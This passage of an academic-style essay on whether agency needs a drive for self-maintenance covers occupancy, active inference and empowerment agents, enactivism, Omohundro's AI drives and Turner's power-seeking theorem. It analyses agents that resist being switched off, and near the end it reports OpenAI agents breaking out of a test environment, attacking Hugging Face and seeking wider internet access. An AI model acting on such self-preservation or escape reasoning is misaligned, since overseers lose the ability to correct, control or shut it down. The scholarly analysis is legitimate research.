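The occupancy agent roamed when it had more than about 15 units of energy and headed for food when it had less. It made 13.3 trips between the two food sources per 1,000 steps. The active inference agent made only 3.8 at d = 0.8, where it lived about as long as the occupancy agent. An empowerment agent also stayed near one source. It looked only five steps ahead, and the other source was eight steps away.

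Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that the occupancy agent combines exploration with survival, while active inference has to trade one for the other. The results support this for agents with similar lifespans, but the measures of exploration are close to what the occupancy principle rewards. Strict active inference agents also lived longer than the occupancy agent, so they would better suit a designer who cared only about keeping a robot running.

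### What death has to cost

The hidden-food experiment also shows that a lot can depend on the value a designer gives to death. Risk and ambiguity are never negative, so every step of life adds to a total that the active inference agent tries to keep low, and death stops that total from growing. When Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set the value of death to zero, all but the stricter agents rated being nearly dead above being well fed, and were in effect rewarded for starving. The homeostatic agent has the same problem if death simply ends its sum.

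The agent's own preferences imply a particular cost of death:

cost = −ln P(dead) / (1 − γ)

If P(dead) is one in a million and γ = 0.99, the penalty is about 1,382. With this penalty, the agent preferred safety to almost everything else. It lived much longer but used far less of the grid, and its behaviour became nearly deterministic whenever its energy fell below 10 to 15 units. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote chose a penalty of 100 for the main comparison because it let the agent both survive and explore. But a penalty of 100 implies that P(dead) is 0.37, which contradicts the one in a million used elsewhere in the same agent. The researchers therefore partly chose the balance between caution and exploration themselves, although the size of the penalty made little difference to the strictest agents.

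The occupancy agent avoids this problem when β is zero or more, because its reward is then never negative and no future is worth less than death, which is worth zero. With a negative β, which Moreno-Bote and colleagues use to approximate empowerment, the reward can be negative. Suppose β = −1 and each of the agent's three actions has five equally likely results. Each step is then worth ln 3 − ln 5, or −0.51, so dying is worth more than continuing. Empowerment itself is never negative, so this is a fault of the approximation.

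Kiefer objects, more fundamentally, that the experiments get death wrong. When a real body dies, it falls apart, and its matter can end up in far more arrangements than before. Death is therefore a state of high entropy, which should attract an agent that seeks entropy. The objection holds if the agent values the variety of states. With β = 1, remains that drifted at random among 20 places would earn ln 20, or 3.00, per step, compared with 1.10 for a living agent with three options in a predictable world. The objection is weaker when β = 0, because a corpse does not act, and Kiefer grants that the dead agent itself causes less entropy. He concludes that the occupancy agent depends on a prior distinction between itself and its surroundings, which the designer provides by listing what counts as an action.

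The three objectives differ most clearly when an animal can survive but has no freedom. Suppose it will live forever in a warm cage with plenty of food and water, but the cage is too small to move in.

| | Homeostatic reward | Active inference | Maximum occupancy (β = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Variables of the body | An expected way of living | The capacity to act |
| What the designer specifies | The variables and their set points | How probable each observation or state is | The available actions and the states that end them |
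| Value of life in the cage | As good as possible | Good only if such a life is normal for the animal | The same as death |
| Where it fails | Needs are met, or death ends the sum | Death costs too little or too much | Nothing limits the agent's future actions |

The last entry matters for agents that cannot die. A homeostatic agent would still regulate its energy if running out were harmless, and an active inference agent would still prefer its normal states, but an occupancy agent would have much less reason to do anything in particular. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that in open space with few constraints, the principle amounts to a random walk. The agent with the pet could not die and still valued the lever, but only because the lever gave it one more action. The purposeful behaviour in the other experiments came largely from the threat of running out of energy, falling over or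 being eaten.

How the program represents that threat also matters. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), tested a reward equal to the entropy of the agent's actions minus the natural logarithm of the number of available actions, H(A|s) − ln |A(s)|. Under this reward, a living agent that chooses evenly among nine actions scores zero, and so does a dead agent with only one. With no reason to avoid death, the agent moved at random and died very quickly.

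## The argument that intentional agency needs a drive to maintain agency

A designer can choose whether to give an agent a drive for curiosity, control or survival. But some philosophers and AI researchers think that a system without a drive to maintain itself has no goals of its own, however well it learns and plans.

Three claims connect goals with self-maintenance, and people often run them together:

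- The constitutive claim is that without a drive to maintain itself, a system has no goals of its own.
- The instrumental claim is that any system with goals will protect its ability to pursue them, because it needs that ability to succeed.
- The selection claim is that only systems that maintain themselves last long enough for anyone to find them.

Only the constitutive claim implies that a system must have the drive to be an agent. The instrumental claim presupposes agency, since a system must have goals before it can need anything to reach them. The selection claim is about which agents we are likely to meet and does not address what makes them agents.

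A chess program may do nothing to stop people switching it off. If the constitutive claim is true, winning is then its programmer's goal, not its own. If the instrumental claim is true, the program would resist being switched off if it understood that this would prevent it from winning and it was able to resist. If the selection claim is true, the program would probably not survive unless people kept copying it.

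### A painting program that has to explain itself

The Painting Fool is a program that its developers hope people will one day take seriously as an artist. At one exhibition, it painted visitors' portraits and wrote a commentary on each. In *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017) imagine that the program could also answer any question truthfully.

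A visitor asks the program why it painted her portrait in that way. It could answer that it had been reading a newspaper article, from which it simulated a mood. If she asks why it was reading the newspaper, the answer is that its programmer told it to, so that it would have an interesting backstory. If she asks why it needs a backstory, the answer is that this makes it appear more creative. The explanation is circular, because the program does creative-looking things in order to look creative. A later method lets such a program invent its own consistent colour preferences, but the same problem returns when she asks why it invented them.

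By this argument, an intrinsic reward does not necessarily give an agent goals of its own either. In the Curious Whispers project, simple robots listened to one another's tunes and sought those neither too familiar nor too strange. When a robot did not find the others' tunes interesting enough, it made its own. Oudeyer and Kaplan would call this reward intrinsic, since it depends on comparing each tune with past ones. Guckelsberger and colleagues doubt that it gives the robots their own goals, because it is unclear how a tune's novelty relates to a robot's continued existence.

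They think the questions can stop only at that existence, and they base this on a framework from Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*. Enactivism is the theory that living things create a meaningful world for themselves through their own activity. The argument has four premises:

1. An intentional agent acts for goals that are its own.
2. A goal is a system's own only if its value to the system derives from the system's concern for its continued existence.
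3. Only a system with constitutive autonomy, under precarious conditions, has such a concern.
4. A system can maintain itself for long in a changing world only if it is adaptive.

It follows that any intentional agent must have constitutive autonomy, and that any lasting one must also be adaptive.

### Being by doing

The second and third premises draw heavily on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who asked what separates an animal from a target-seeking torpedo. Both sense a target and steer towards it. Researchers in cybernetics had explained purposeful behaviour by this kind of feedback, but Jonas thought the explanation was incomplete. A torpedo exists whether it is running or in storage. For an organism, "to be going is its very existence", because its body falls apart unless its metabolism keeps rebuilding it. The organism therefore always has something to lose, and Jonas saw this as the most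 basic form of concern.

Froese and Ziemke call an organism's way of existing "being by doing". An organism that permanently stops all activity is no longer an organism, whereas a robot with a flat battery is still the same robot. They also argue that a designer cannot create concern by adding a signal for it. One robot had two inputs that its designer intended to represent hunger and thirst, which influenced its behaviour but had that meaning only for an observer. The same objection would apply to a homeostatic agent whose energy level is just a number in a program.

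Constitutive autonomy is the capacity to generate and sustain one's own identity. The standard example is a living cell, whose metabolism produces the membrane that keeps its chemicals close enough together for metabolism to continue. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis. The parts of a watch also work together, but a spring does not produce a cogwheel, and someone has to make both. Froese and Ziemke require only that the system generate its identity "at some level of description", so their condition does not restrict agency to things made of cells.

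Precariousness is the further condition that the system would cease to exist if it stopped this activity, even if nothing outside threatened it. Guckelsberger and colleagues imagine a self-producing system that nothing ever disturbs, which would still have to keep producing itself.

Self-production alone allows only a crude form of value, because an event either destroys the system or doesn't. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, introduced adaptivity to account for differences of degree. Suppose a cell dies if its energy falls below 20 units. A merely robust cell tolerates a fall from 90 to 30 but does nothing about it. An adaptive cell detects that it is moving towards the boundary and acts to slow or reverse the fall, such as by swimming towards sugar. For the adaptive cell, some events are worse than others even if none of them kills it.

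This is a second reason to require adaptivity, besides survival in a changing world. Froese and Ziemke think an agent cannot make sense of its surroundings unless it can distinguish better from worse in this way. They present both conditions as necessary but not sufficient for intentional agency.

### A robot on a table

Bourgine and Stewart proposed a less demanding condition for a system to be cognitive: it must use what it senses to trigger actions that keep it within some limit. Their example is a robot that doesn't produce itself but meets the condition by moving around on a table without stopping or falling off. They also described a chemical system that produces itself but has nothing we could reasonably call sensation or action.

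In reply, Froese and Ziemke imagine that the experimenter adds a rule that the robot must stay on one side of the table. The robot would then stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, even though the limit exists only for the experimenter and crossing it makes no difference to the robot.

This works well against arbitrary limits, but falling off a table could break the robot, which makes a difference to the robot. A robot that learns from penalties is harder still to dismiss, because if a penalty for crossing the middle changes what the robot does later, the limit affects the robot's own organisation. Froese and Ziemke can reply that the robot still has nothing to lose, but this relies on the disputed second premise.

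They admit in a footnote that the link between meaning and precarious existence is not logically necessary, and suggest judging it by how coherent a theory it makes possible. This is a reasonable way to defend a theory of life and mind, but it gives someone with an equally coherent theory little reason to deny that a machine without metabolism has goals.

### Does it matter whose goal it is?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would reject the question the argument sets out to answer. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards a system means predicting its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. If this works reliably, in Dennett's view the system has those beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact about whether they are really its own. On this view, a chess program wants to win in the same sense as a human player does.

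Guckelsberger and colleagues object that we could apply this stance to any system, such as by saying that a stone wants to stay where it is. Dennett's defenders can answer that the stance does distinguish a stone from a chess program. We learn nothing about the stone by giving it wants that we couldn't learn from its weight, but anyone playing against the program does much better by asking what it is trying to do than by studying its circuits.

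But it does not distinguish a system that has its own goals from one that carries out someone else's. Enactivists think we know this difference from our own experience, since things matter to us and not only to whoever predicts our behaviour. I see no way for either side to settle this by examining behaviour, because both can agree on everything the chess program will do.

Ownership also cannot depend simply on where a goal came from. Natural selection shaped people's appetites, and parents, teachers and friends shaped many of their ambitions. A woman who became a doctor because her mother encouraged her still has her own reasons for treating patients. Guckelsberger and colleagues accept that human values come from a network of influences. On their account, a goal's ownership depends on whether it now serves the system's continued existence, and its origin need not matter.

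This reply makes the painting example less convincing. The visitor's questions seemed damaging because they led back to the programmer, but enough questions to a person would lead back to parents and ancestors. A bird looks for worms because it wants to eat, and it eats to stay alive. If we ask why it wants to stay alive, the obvious answer is that birds without that tendency left few descendants. This explains why the bird has the concern, just as a programmer's decision explains why a robot has its reward. Jonas would say that the bird needs no further reason, because being a bird consists in staying alive. But if an explanation can stop at a basic concern for survival, we need an argument for why it could not also stop at a basic concern for learning.

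### People who choose to die, and beings who cannot

Some people act against their own survival. A soldier may throw himself on a grenade to save others, and a hunger striker may starve for a political cause. These are among the clearest examples of intentional action, and the goal in each case is the person's own.

An enactivist can reply that a person maintains more than a metabolism. Varela, one of the founders of the theory, thought nervous systems and social systems could be autonomous too. The hunger striker might therefore be preserving her identity as a member of a movement, even though doing so harms her body. This is plausible in some cases, but it stretches the meaning of "existence". If acting on any deep commitment counts as maintaining one's identity, the second premise means little more than that agents act on their commitments, and a machine might do that without being precarious.

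A more modest reply is that the soldier could form his goal only because he was a living being, even though the goal doesn't serve his life. That may be true of soldiers, but it makes self-maintenance a condition for forming the goal instead of the source of the goal's value. We would need some other reason to think that only self-maintenance could make it possible to form such goals.

The opposite case is a being whose survival is guaranteed. If a violinist became indestructible and no longer needed food, sleep or air, but still wanted to master a difficult sonata, it would be strange to say that mastering it was no longer her goal.

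Enactivists might answer that a person who is no longer at risk developed her concerns while she still was. That answer would not cover a being that was never at risk. Our intuitions about such a being are less reliable, though, because we can easily give it a human psychology without noticing. Much of the maximum occupancy agents' purposeful behaviour came from the threat of death, so one kind of purpose can disappear along with the danger. But an agent that seeks learning progress has reasons to choose one activity over another even if nothing can harm it. If enactivists deny that these reasons are the agent's own, they cannot argue for this by saying that its behaviour lacks direction.

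A narrower claim survives these objections best. Events can be good or bad for a precarious system in a clear sense, because some help it continue and others destroy it. It is much less clear what would be good or bad for a painting program. But having something at stake is different from having a goal. The soldier's goal goes against what is good for his body, and a machine might pursue a goal even though nothing is good or bad for it.

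### Less demanding accounts of agency

Several philosophers would require much less than self-maintenance for agency. Patrick Butlin argues that systems that learn from reward can meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that also plan ahead with a model of their environment may act for reasons. Leonard Dung treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy and long-term planning. Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an ’I’*, holds that agents must be able to sense and manipulate an external world, and concludes that some AI models are already low-level agents.

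*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a precise test of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would be just as happy with another action guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, since he would still want to start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

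Later versions of the definition allow for several reasons at once. Someone might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, but would keep her money if giving brought only one of these benefits. The researchers also provide a behavioural version, which they use to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning agents and language models. This version matches the one based on the agent's beliefs only if the agent always adapts in the best way and changes its behaviour only to gain more of what it values.

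This test suggests another explanation of what is wrong with The Painting Fool. The program would still read the newspaper even if visitors were certain to find it creative either way, because its code makes it do so. Appearing creative is therefore not a goal that guides its behaviour, which is enough to explain why the goal seems to be its designers'. If a program instead learned to read newspapers because visitors gave it higher ratings afterwards, and stopped when reading no longer affected the ratings, its answer to the visitor would describe what controls its behaviour, even though it had no concern for its survival.

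An enactivist could object that Ward and colleagues begin with a utility function, a measure of how good each outcome is for the agent, and so take for granted that outcomes matter to the agent, while the constitutive argument tries to explain why they do. The objection is fair if that is what we want to explain. But the test does separate aims from side effects, which is much of what we need to judge whether someone meant to deceive us or whom to blame for a fire.

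The disagreement arises partly because people start from different examples of agency. In *Agency* (2026), the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie observes that philosophers usually take human intentional action as their model, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler agency. The enactivists start from single cells instead. This helps them explain what a bacterium and a person have in common, but they then have to explain how a hunger strike arises from the same concern as swimming towards sugar. Guckelsberger and colleagues call closing the gap between minimal agents and humans one of the biggest challenges for their approach.

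### From staying alive to staying able to act

Even if the constitutive argument succeeded, it would establish only a concern for existence. A drive to maintain agency is a drive to preserve the capacity to sense and act, and an organism can give up much of its capacity to act while continuing to exist. A bacterial spore can survive for years while doing almost nothing. A young sea squirt swims until it finds somewhere to settle, then attaches itself and absorbs much of its nervous system. Conversely, a prisoner might risk her life to escape, although she would be safer in her cell.

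The phrase "being by doing" makes this gap easy to overlook, because "doing" covers both the chemistry that rebuilds a cell's membrane and the behaviour an animal uses to find food. When a person is in a coma, their cells still rebuild their membranes, but the person does not look for food.

Froese and Ziemke's second condition, adaptivity, comes closer to a drive to maintain agency. They define it as regulating one's sensing and acting to stay within the limits of viability, so an adaptive system has to be able to act. But a system can use an ability in order to survive without having a drive to preserve that ability. An animal that uses its eyes to find food need not have any tendency to protect its eyesight when food is plentiful.

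Guckelsberger and colleagues point out that an agent whose sensors or limbs no longer work cannot counteract disturbances or obtain energy. An agent's control over its surroundings is therefore a reasonable indication of how viable it is, so they propose empowerment as the drive. This argument is convincing for an animal that has to find its own food, but less so for one kept permanently in a cage with everything it needs, because losing control would not shorten its life.

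The step is also instrumental rather than constitutive. If an agent preserves its ability to act because it needs that ability to survive, then agency is a means to existence. The constitutive argument therefore can't establish a drive to maintain agency on its own.

### Staying switched on to fetch the coffee

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to preserve themselves, protect their goals from change, improve their own abilities and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives", meaning that they will be present unless something counteracts them. Designers don't have to build a drive in this sense into the agent as a reward, because it follows from planning.

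Ward and colleagues use the example of a robot that fetches coffee. It has to get the beans, operate the machine and prevent anyone from switching it off before it finishes. By their definition, the robot intends all three. If someone guaranteed that the robot would stay on, it would no longer need to stop people from switching it off, just as it would skip getting the beans if they were already in the machine.

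The goal limits this sort of self-preservation. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to stay on, unless its goal also covers tomorrow's coffee. It also has no reason to resist being switched off if it doesn't know that this might happen, or if its goal is to be switched off. An agent with an intrinsic drive to survive would resist in all of these cases if it saw the danger.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized Omohundro's idea into what is known as instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that it combines two claims. One is that things such as resources and survival would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The other is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because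 he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. So to predict what an agent will do, we need to know what else it cares about.

### The power-seeking theorem

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the instrumental claim a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They consider an agent in a world with a finite number of states, each with a reward, and define the power of a state s as

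POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · 𝔼[V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*_R(s, γ) is the discounted reward a perfect planner would collect from s onwards if its reward function were R. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the agent's ability to achieve whatever goals it turns out to have.

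Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or go to any of three rooms, between which it can then move freely. The off state and the three rooms have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and at every step the agent earns the reward of the state it is in. Averaged over all 24 possible orders, the off state has a reward of 2.5, so its power is 2.5. From any room, the agent can go to the best of the three rooms, which has a reward of 4 in 18 orders and 3 in the other six, so each room has a power of 3.75. In the 18 orders where a room has the reward of 4, the best policy is to stay on.

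The proof uses a symmetry. In any order where the off state has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of one of the rooms makes the agent prefer that room. Every order in which the agent prefers to switch off therefore has at least one counterpart in which it prefers to stay on.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If the possible futures from one state include a relabelled copy of the possible futures from another, the state with more options has at least as much power under most rearrangements of the rewards. "Most" means that at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. Under an extra condition on which states the agent can reach by other routes, moving towards more options also tends to be optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that the symmetries these results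 require occur automatically in many environments where someone can shut down or destroy the agent.

These agents maximise whatever reward they have, and staying switched on is usually the best way to do so. They have no drive for power or survival, so the theorem supports the instrumental claim but not the constitutive one.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns perfect planners. A real agent may not see that an action will close off its options, or may not plan far enough ahead for this to matter. Turner's thesis makes this limitation less serious by extending the theory from optimal policies to policies that real systems learn.

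The larger problem is that counting rearrangements of rewards does not show what a particular agent will do. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that assigns a reward of 3 to being off and at most 2 to everything else. Most rearrangements of these rewards would keep it on, but the agent acts on its actual rewards, so it will switch itself off. The count would help us predict an unknown agent's behavior if its rewards were equally likely to be in any order. Designers do not choose rewards this way, and training does not produce every possible goal equally often.

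The result also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, which the agent can never leave. Inside it, the agent can move among many harmless states, such as counting different sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and the three rooms remain, the highest of twelve different rewards will be in Dreamland in 75% of the possible orderings of those rewards. By the same reasoning as before, most agents should now choose Dreamland.

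One could reply that a sensible agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and so would value all the states in Dreamland about equally. Thorstad finds this plausible, but if it is right, we cannot infer much from the number of states about whether an agent will avoid being switched off either. The causal entropic forces principle has a similar weakness, since it counts the different places where a dead agent could lie as different futures.

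Showing that agents keep their options open also falls well short of showing that they take power from others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that, when the future counts almost as much as the present, optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad objects that they do not prove this, and that an agent could equally use its power to help people or save whales. He also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

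Thorstad's objections weaken the theorem as a forecast more than they weaken Omohundro's original point. The coffee robot has a reason to stay on as long as it needs to be on to fetch the coffee and knows this, regardless of how many reward functions would favor staying on.

Behaviour is better evidence of whether agents act on such reasons. Thorstad reports that the language model GPT-4o refused, for good moral reasons, when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But what a model says about an imaginary case may differ from what it does during a long task. In August 2026, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, later said that the agents had also worked hard to get better internet access, often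 because it might be generally useful.

The instrumental claim predicts this behaviour, although a single incident does not show how common it is. Some of the agents also sacrificed their working environments to pass information to others. That is hard to explain if each agent had an overriding drive to preserve itself, but it is compatible with agents treating self-preservation as a means, which they give up when something else serves the goal better.

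### Which agents last

The selection claim is true of many fragile systems. A cell that stopped repairing itself would soon fall apart, so nearly all the cells we find maintain themselves. But a rock lasts without maintaining itself, a calculator lasts because its owner looks after it, and software can last for decades if people keep copying it. Persistence is therefore poor evidence that a system maintains itself, unless we know that it would otherwise have fallen apart and that nothing else was preserving it.

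Evolution also does not select for survival alone. Adult mayflies cannot feed, and most die within about a day, but in that time they fly and find mates. Selection would have favored a longer adult life only if it had led to more offspring. This fits the earlier finding that the reward that most increases fitness depends on the agent's circumstances and need not be a reward for staying alive.

The selection claim can't save the constitutive argument either, because Froese and Ziemke classify a system by how it is organised now and explicitly set aside its history. A cell that formed by chance a minute ago would have constitutive autonomy before selection could act on it, even if it were going to fall apart within the hour.

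## Whether an artificial agent can meet the conditions

Under the enactivist argument, a system must sustain its own identity (constitutive autonomy) and, to last in a changing world, must also avoid threats to its viability (adaptivity). Neither condition is defined in terms of cells or chemistry, so a machine might satisfy both.

### Empowerment as a sign of viability

Guckelsberger and Salge (2016) argue in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* that a drive for empowerment can satisfy both conditions. An agent whose sensors or limbs have failed cannot feed or defend itself, and its empowerment is zero. They infer that it will fall apart unless someone rescues it, so they treat zero empowerment as the boundary of viability.

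They prefer using empowerment to using the agent's energy level. If someone switches off a robot with a full battery, its energy level stays high, but its empowerment drops to zero because it can no longer do anything. They conclude that a robot that maintained its empowerment would try to stop people from switching it off.

Guckelsberger and Salge argue that an agent can have constitutive autonomy by maintaining its empowerment, because this process is circular. An agent that keeps its empowerment above zero also keeps its ability to go on doing so. They compare this with autopoiesis, in which a system keeps its own organisation constant. For adaptivity, they imagine an agent on a narrow bridge in the wind. A gust is more likely to blow the agent off when it is near the edge, so its expected empowerment is lower there, and it moves away before it is harmed.

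The claim that empowerment-maximising agents stay alive rests on simulations in *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control* (Guckelsberger and Polani, 2014). Three agents took turns at a shared food store, which regrew at a fixed rate up to a maximum of 12 units. On its turn, an agent could wait or eat two units. A satisfied agent that waited became needy, and a needy agent that did not eat died, so each had to eat at least every second turn. The agents received no reward for survival. They knew the rules and chose the action with the highest expected empowerment, given an initial assumption about whether the others would eat greedily or sparingly.

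When food was slightly scarce and each agent expected the others to eat sparingly, the agents ate freely while the store was full and began to save when it ran low. Agents that looked further ahead started saving sooner. Guckelsberger and Polani then ran 21,600 simulations across 27 levels of scarcity. The share of survivors dropped suddenly at the level where the food could no longer keep all three agents alive, even if they ate as little as possible.

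However, when food was very scarce and the agents expected greedy rivals, they predicted that they would die whatever they did. Every option then had zero empowerment, so some agents became indifferent between eating and starving while there was still food in the store. Their predictions could be wrong, since the death of one rival would leave more food for the others. An agent that relies on its own predictions can therefore calculate zero empowerment while it still has a chance of surviving.

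An agent that maximizes its empowerment can also notice danger too late. Suppose a robot on an open floor has enough battery for 500 steps, calculates its empowerment five steps ahead, and is 20 steps from the charger. Its empowerment stays the same until it has enough battery for fewer than five steps, and by then it can't reach the charger. Empowerment tracks viability only if the agent looks far enough ahead and predicts well.

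A more obvious objection is that a programmer still wrote the agent's objective. Guckelsberger and Salge reply that empowerment is intrinsic enough, because it depends on what the agent can do and sense, regardless of what its sensors mean. They also hope designers could create environments in which such a drive emerges without anyone writing it. If enactivists are right that a goal belongs to a system because it now serves the system's existence, wherever the goal came from, then the objection is not decisive.

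A more damaging objection is that an agent that cannot die can have high empowerment. On the open floor described earlier, a game character with unlimited lives and a mortal animal with the same moves would both have 3.17 bits of empowerment over two steps, so the number does not measure whether either has anything to lose. Guckelsberger and Salge accept that empowerment maximisation "will not, of itself, bring about such a precarious existence", so the danger has to come from the agent's body or surroundings.

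The circularity doesn't establish constitutive autonomy either. Suppose a program always moves enough money into a bank account to cover its monthly fee. Keeping the account open preserves the program's ability to keep it open, but the program produces neither the account nor itself. A cell's processes, by contrast, produce the parts that carry them out. Guckelsberger and Salge concede that they assumed a boundary between the agent and the world and didn't show that the agent creates one. A drive for empowerment can therefore make an agent adaptive if it is already precarious, but the drive doesn't make the agent precarious or self-producing.

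### Active inference and self-sustaining habits

Engineers have found it difficult to build machines that physically produce themselves. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, consider Di Paolo's proposed substitute, a self-sustaining habit. Smoking every morning, for example, strengthens the patterns in a smoker's nerves and muscles that make her likely to smoke the next morning. The habit sustains itself even though it harms her body, and it is precarious because it disappears if she stops for long enough. A robot with such habits would have "sensorimotor autonomy" and could judge situations by whether they helped keep its habits going.

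Kiverstein and colleagues argue that active inference could model this mathematically. Because the free energy principle applies to almost anything, they first distinguish two kinds of active inference. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam affect each other's swing, and one can describe each as inferring the other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference. In "adaptive" active inference, a system compares possible sequences of actions and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy, which a pendulum cannot do.

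Kiverstein and colleagues' main example is a bacterium simulated by Tschantz and colleagues, which could either swim forwards or tumble to change direction. It swam when it expected swimming to lead towards food and tumbled when it expected to gain more from tumbling, learning about the effects of tumbling as it did so. Kiverstein and colleagues see this switching as adaptivity. They take the simulation to model sensorimotor autonomy, but not biological autonomy.

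Kiverstein and colleagues make an informal case for autonomy itself, using Markov blankets, which are sets of sensory and active states through which the inside and outside of a system influence each other. If each part of a system has its own blanket, and its actions keep other parts in the states they need, the parts together sustain the whole. They leave formal models of this to future research.

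Several enactivists think the mathematics is wrong for the purpose:

- Raja and colleagues object that a cell produces its own membrane, whereas a system's internal states do not produce its Markov blanket.
- Nave argues that organisms constantly replace their material, so a modeller must already know how the organism is organised before drawing a blanket around it.
- Di Paolo and co-workers argue that development and learning change which states are possible for an organism, while a system that always returns to the same steady state forgets its history.
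- Aguilera and colleagues argue that the equations require the agent and its environment to influence each other symmetrically, whereas a real agent regulates the exchange.

Kiverstein and colleagues answer the last two objections by treating the models as idealisations. A real system can depart from the assumptions for a while and still fit them on average. They add that an agent that balances exploration against reaching its goals must keep reorganising itself, so its history does matter.

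This is a reasonable defence of active inference as a way to describe organisms, but it doesn't show that an artificial agent running the equations is autonomous. Even a perfect model of how a cell repairs its membrane doesn't repair a membrane. The equations can make an agent adaptive, but whether it is autonomous depends on how it is built.

Habits are more promising, because a robot could have a habit that really would disappear without practice. But keeping a habit going is probably not enough to make a goal one's own. Someone who bites his nails and wishes he didn't has a self-sustaining habit, yet we would hardly call nail-biting one of his goals.

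### Grading agency in a maze

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, drop the requirement that an agent maintain itself. They count a system as an agent if it acts on its beliefs and desires, its actions follow rationally from them, and an observer can use them to explain its actions. They then use empowerment to measure how much agency the system has.

Wilson and colleagues use a T-shaped maze as their test. One arm, chosen at random, contains cheese, and the other contains an electric shock. An agent that enters either arm stays there and keeps observing the same thing. Before choosing an arm, it can visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. The researchers calculate empowerment one step ahead from the agent's own beliefs.

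| Situation | Outcomes the agent can choose between | Empowerment | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first move | The cue, or a random result in either arm | 1 bit | Intermediate |
| After visiting the cue | Cheese, shock or the cue | 1.585 bits | High |
| In an arm | None | 0 bits | Zero |

The result illustrates how information can increase control. Before visiting the cue, the agent cannot tell the left arm from the right, so two of its three actions are equivalent for it. As a measure of agency, however, the grades describe the agent's situations better than the agent itself. An agent that reads the cue and then takes the cheese goes from intermediate to high to zero, and oddly scores zero just when it has got what it wanted.

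Empowerment also depends on how researchers define the observations. Wilson and colleagues point out that in a standard software version of the maze, which has 24 distinct observations, empowerment is at its maximum before the first move.

### Bodies that can fail

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) proposes two requirements for giving an artificial agent something to lose. The agent's sensors, motors and decision rule must be part of its environment, so that events there can damage them. Some states must also be final, so that the agent is not restarted after it dies, as it would be in a standard simulator.

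Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that such an agent needs a homeostatic drive to avoid final states. Over a long life in an unpredictable world, the agent would best satisfy this drive by keeping control over many possible futures, so they add a drive for empowerment. They suggest ways to simulate vulnerability, such as a camera that loses resolution when energy is low, joints that weaken with wear, and damage that alters the agent's decision rule. They acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist being switched off or corrected.

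The paper proposes a framework but does not build an agent that combines all its parts. It cites earlier experiments on separate parts as support, such as those in which maximum occupancy agents went straight to food when their energy was low.

*AGI Needs Hunger* (2026), likewise a position paper, argues that artificial general intelligence will need "artificial hunger", an internal pressure to maintain its own energy supply, to have real agency. It offers design guidelines and testable predictions but does not report a working system. *Energentic Intelligence* (2025) similarly proposes agents that act to keep themselves running when energy is scarce, rather than to complete tasks.

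A physical need for energy is not enough for constitutive autonomy. Many robot vacuum cleaners return to their chargers before their batteries run out. They detect an approaching limit and act to avoid it, which is a simple form of adaptivity. But a vacuum cleaner that doesn't reach its charger is still the same machine, and someone can carry it there. If its parts also wore out, it would be more vulnerable, but it still wouldn't produce itself, just as a rusting car doesn't.

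A robot would come closer to meeting the condition if it made and replaced its own parts and would fall apart if it stopped. This would be true even if an engineer had designed the first version, because the condition concerns how the system is organised now.

### Whether a simulated need puts anything at stake

Giving an agent a simulated body is much easier. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026), an active inference agent lives in a 6 × 6 grid and dies if its level of food, water or oxygen falls too low. Its food and water levels fall by one per step. To drink, it has to go underwater, where it loses two levels of oxygen per step, and it recovers only one per step on land. Its best action therefore depends on which need is most urgent.

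*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes a virtual agent that has to meet three separate needs. According to the paper, when the agent incorrectly infers how to meet them, it moves "toward its own oblivion" and registers this as distress.

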